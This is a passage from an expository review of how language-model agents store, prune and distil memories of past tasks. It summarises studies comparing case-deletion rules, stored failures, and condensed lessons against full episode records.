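In the earlier example, clerks approve 90% of the requests that fit a certain description, and copying the nearest case is wrong 18% of the time. Under Wilson's rule, a refusal survives only if at least two of its three neighbours are also refusals, which has a probability of

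3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Each approval has a 0.972 probability of being kept. About 99.7% of the remaining cases are then approvals, and copying the decision from the nearest case is wrong about 10.3% of the time, close to the 10% error rate of the best possible rule.

The rule also deletes correct exceptions. If a company rightly refused a refund to guests who had left the hot tap running, and the most similar complaints all ended in approval, the rule deletes the refusal. Yet that refusal is the best precedent for the next guest who leaves a tap running. Xiong and colleagues judge a case by what happens after the agent retrieves it, so their rule could keep such an exception. But it can also delete a useful case that happened to be retrieved for difficult tasks. A fairer measure would compare the agent's success on those tasks with and without the case.

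Smyth and Keane's *Remembering to Forget* (1995) addresses a different danger, that a program deleting rarely used cases to save time may lose the only case that solves a certain kind of problem. They define a case's *coverage* as the set of problems the program can solve by adapting that case. Their method first deletes cases whose coverage other cases duplicate, and deletes irreplaceable ones last. Stocker notes that deletion then takes into account which problems the case base can still solve, as well as speed. For example, if a case base holds thirty complaints about cold showers and one about bats in the attic, the method would start with the shower complaints, even if the bat complaint is the least used.

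Xiong and colleagues tested a frequency rule that shrank the case bases by 60% to 85%, and no agent lost more than 1.5 points. This is encouraging for storage, but an average score would hardly change if the agent lost a case that only one task in a thousand needs. Preserving coverage also takes a lot of computation with a language model, because an engineer would again have to run the model to test each case.

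### Random memories and stored feedback

Even a case base of correct answers may not help. In *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory*, Michelman, Baratalipour and Abueg (2025) had two of Google's first Gemini models solve training problems and store the solutions that reached the right answer. Later prompts included up to three of the models' own solutions as examples. The tasks were formal logic, questions about coloured objects, and keeping track of objects that people swap. The table shows accuracy in percent for a single answer with step-by-step reasoning.

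| Task | Model | No examples | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Pro | 47 | 12 | 12 |
| Logic | Ultra | 49 | 26 | 34 |
| Coloured objects | Pro | 84 | 88 | 83 |
| Coloured objects | Ultra | 80 | 79 | 44 |
| Swapped objects | Pro | 49 | 82 | 82 |
| Swapped objects | Ultra | 78 | 92 | 52 |

Random examples did better than similar ones in three of the six rows, equally well in two and worse in one. Michelman and colleagues suspect that the similar examples were too much like one another and that this repetition misled the models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because each version built up its case base using its own retrieval method, so the two case bases contained different solutions. The losses in logic may also come from storing bad reasoning. Those questions have only three possible answers, so bad reasoning often reaches the right one, and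 a filter that checks only the answer will store it.

Yin and Leake also store failures. After a wrong answer, they tell the model only that it was wrong and prompt it for an explanation, which becomes part of the case. Across their 18 combinations of model and subject, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points compared with using no cases, and the difference was significant in four. In a second version, the model gets another attempt after a wrong answer, and the case is stored only if one of the two attempts is right. The average gain was 3.0 points. This version changes both the feedback and the rule for storing cases, so it is unclear which change helped.

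One of their examples shows how a stored mistake can be useful. GPT-4.1 nano misread a passage from President Andrew Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts, then corrected itself and noted that the passage was about individual rights. The model was later asked which president had written the same passage. It linked the passage to Andrew Jackson and the Bank of the United States when it didn't have the stored case, but answered correctly when it did.

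### Whole episodes or distilled lessons

An agent's record of one task can run to thousands of words, so many systems have a language model condense it into a short lesson. Shortened thinking traces often worked better than full ones in mathematics, but the evidence for agents is mixed, partly because few studies compare lessons and full records from the same experience.

Guo and colleagues found that stored programs were better than written insights on nearly all their new tasks. Both tests used the same language model, but the programs came from the agent's own successes and the insights came from human competitors. Ma and colleagues report the opposite. Their method distils past work into facts, warnings, reusable procedures and an ordered series of cases, and it matched or beat few-shot prompting on all six of their tasks. But their few-shot prompt had only a few examples, meant to show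 the structure of an answer, so the two methods did not draw on the same amount of experience.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model and the past episodes fixed. Without any memory, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of the tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. It completed 73% with all the logs of past attempts in its prompt, and 65% to 68% with lessons that three different methods had drawn from those logs. One method reached 76% when it was also given the correct solutions as additional feedback. With GPT-5 mini, the same method scored 10%, compared with 14% for no memory and 23% for the logs.

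The damage seems to come mainly from repeated rewriting. Zhang and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved all 19 puzzles. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the puzzles after ten rounds. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may fail a puzzle it solved before. But average accuracy also fell in a repetition with 33 puzzles and ten runs, from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten.

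Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the lessons go wrong: the model groups episodes that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits the lesson too closely to a narrow set of tasks. The first problem can also affect case-based retrieval, but a stored episode still contains the details that would reveal the mistake. One way to keep some of the evidence is to record how many separate episodes led to each lesson and preserve that count when lessons merge, as *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) does.

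Stronger models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four agents full control over their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it kept part of its gain, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell back to its starting level or below. Each peak is the highest of many measurements, so measuring from it somewhat exaggerates the decline.

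An agent can also keep both forms. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) link each lesson to a summary of the episode behind it and to the full record. They prompt the agent to look these up if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failure. They tested this on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. Every method used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the same past episodes, marked only as successes or failures.

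| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| Three earlier methods | 80.3 to 81.7 |
| Lessons only | 87.0 |
| Lessons linked to their episodes | 90.2 |

The lessons by themselves did much better than the earlier methods. Each lesson came from a single episode and was never rewritten, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeated revision causes the harm.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often an agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. The rate was 6.5% with lessons only and 4.5% with linked episodes. Rerunning the agent without memory gave 9.7%, so a failure with memory may not be caused by the memory. A language model examined 355 such failures across five memory methods and traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one household task, the agent followed a stored rule that the job was finished once an object stood beside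 a lit lamp. The episode behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent did not have access to that episode.

The links explain only part of the last 3.2 points. In the three sets of benchmarks that Lee and colleagues analysed, the agent opened a past episode in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Those runs had the largest advantage over lessons alone, but runs in which it opened nothing also had an advantage, so the instruction to question a lesson before following it may have helped by itself. Lee and colleagues did not test the episodes without the lessons, so their results show that keeping the original records helps, but not that an agent also needs the lessons.
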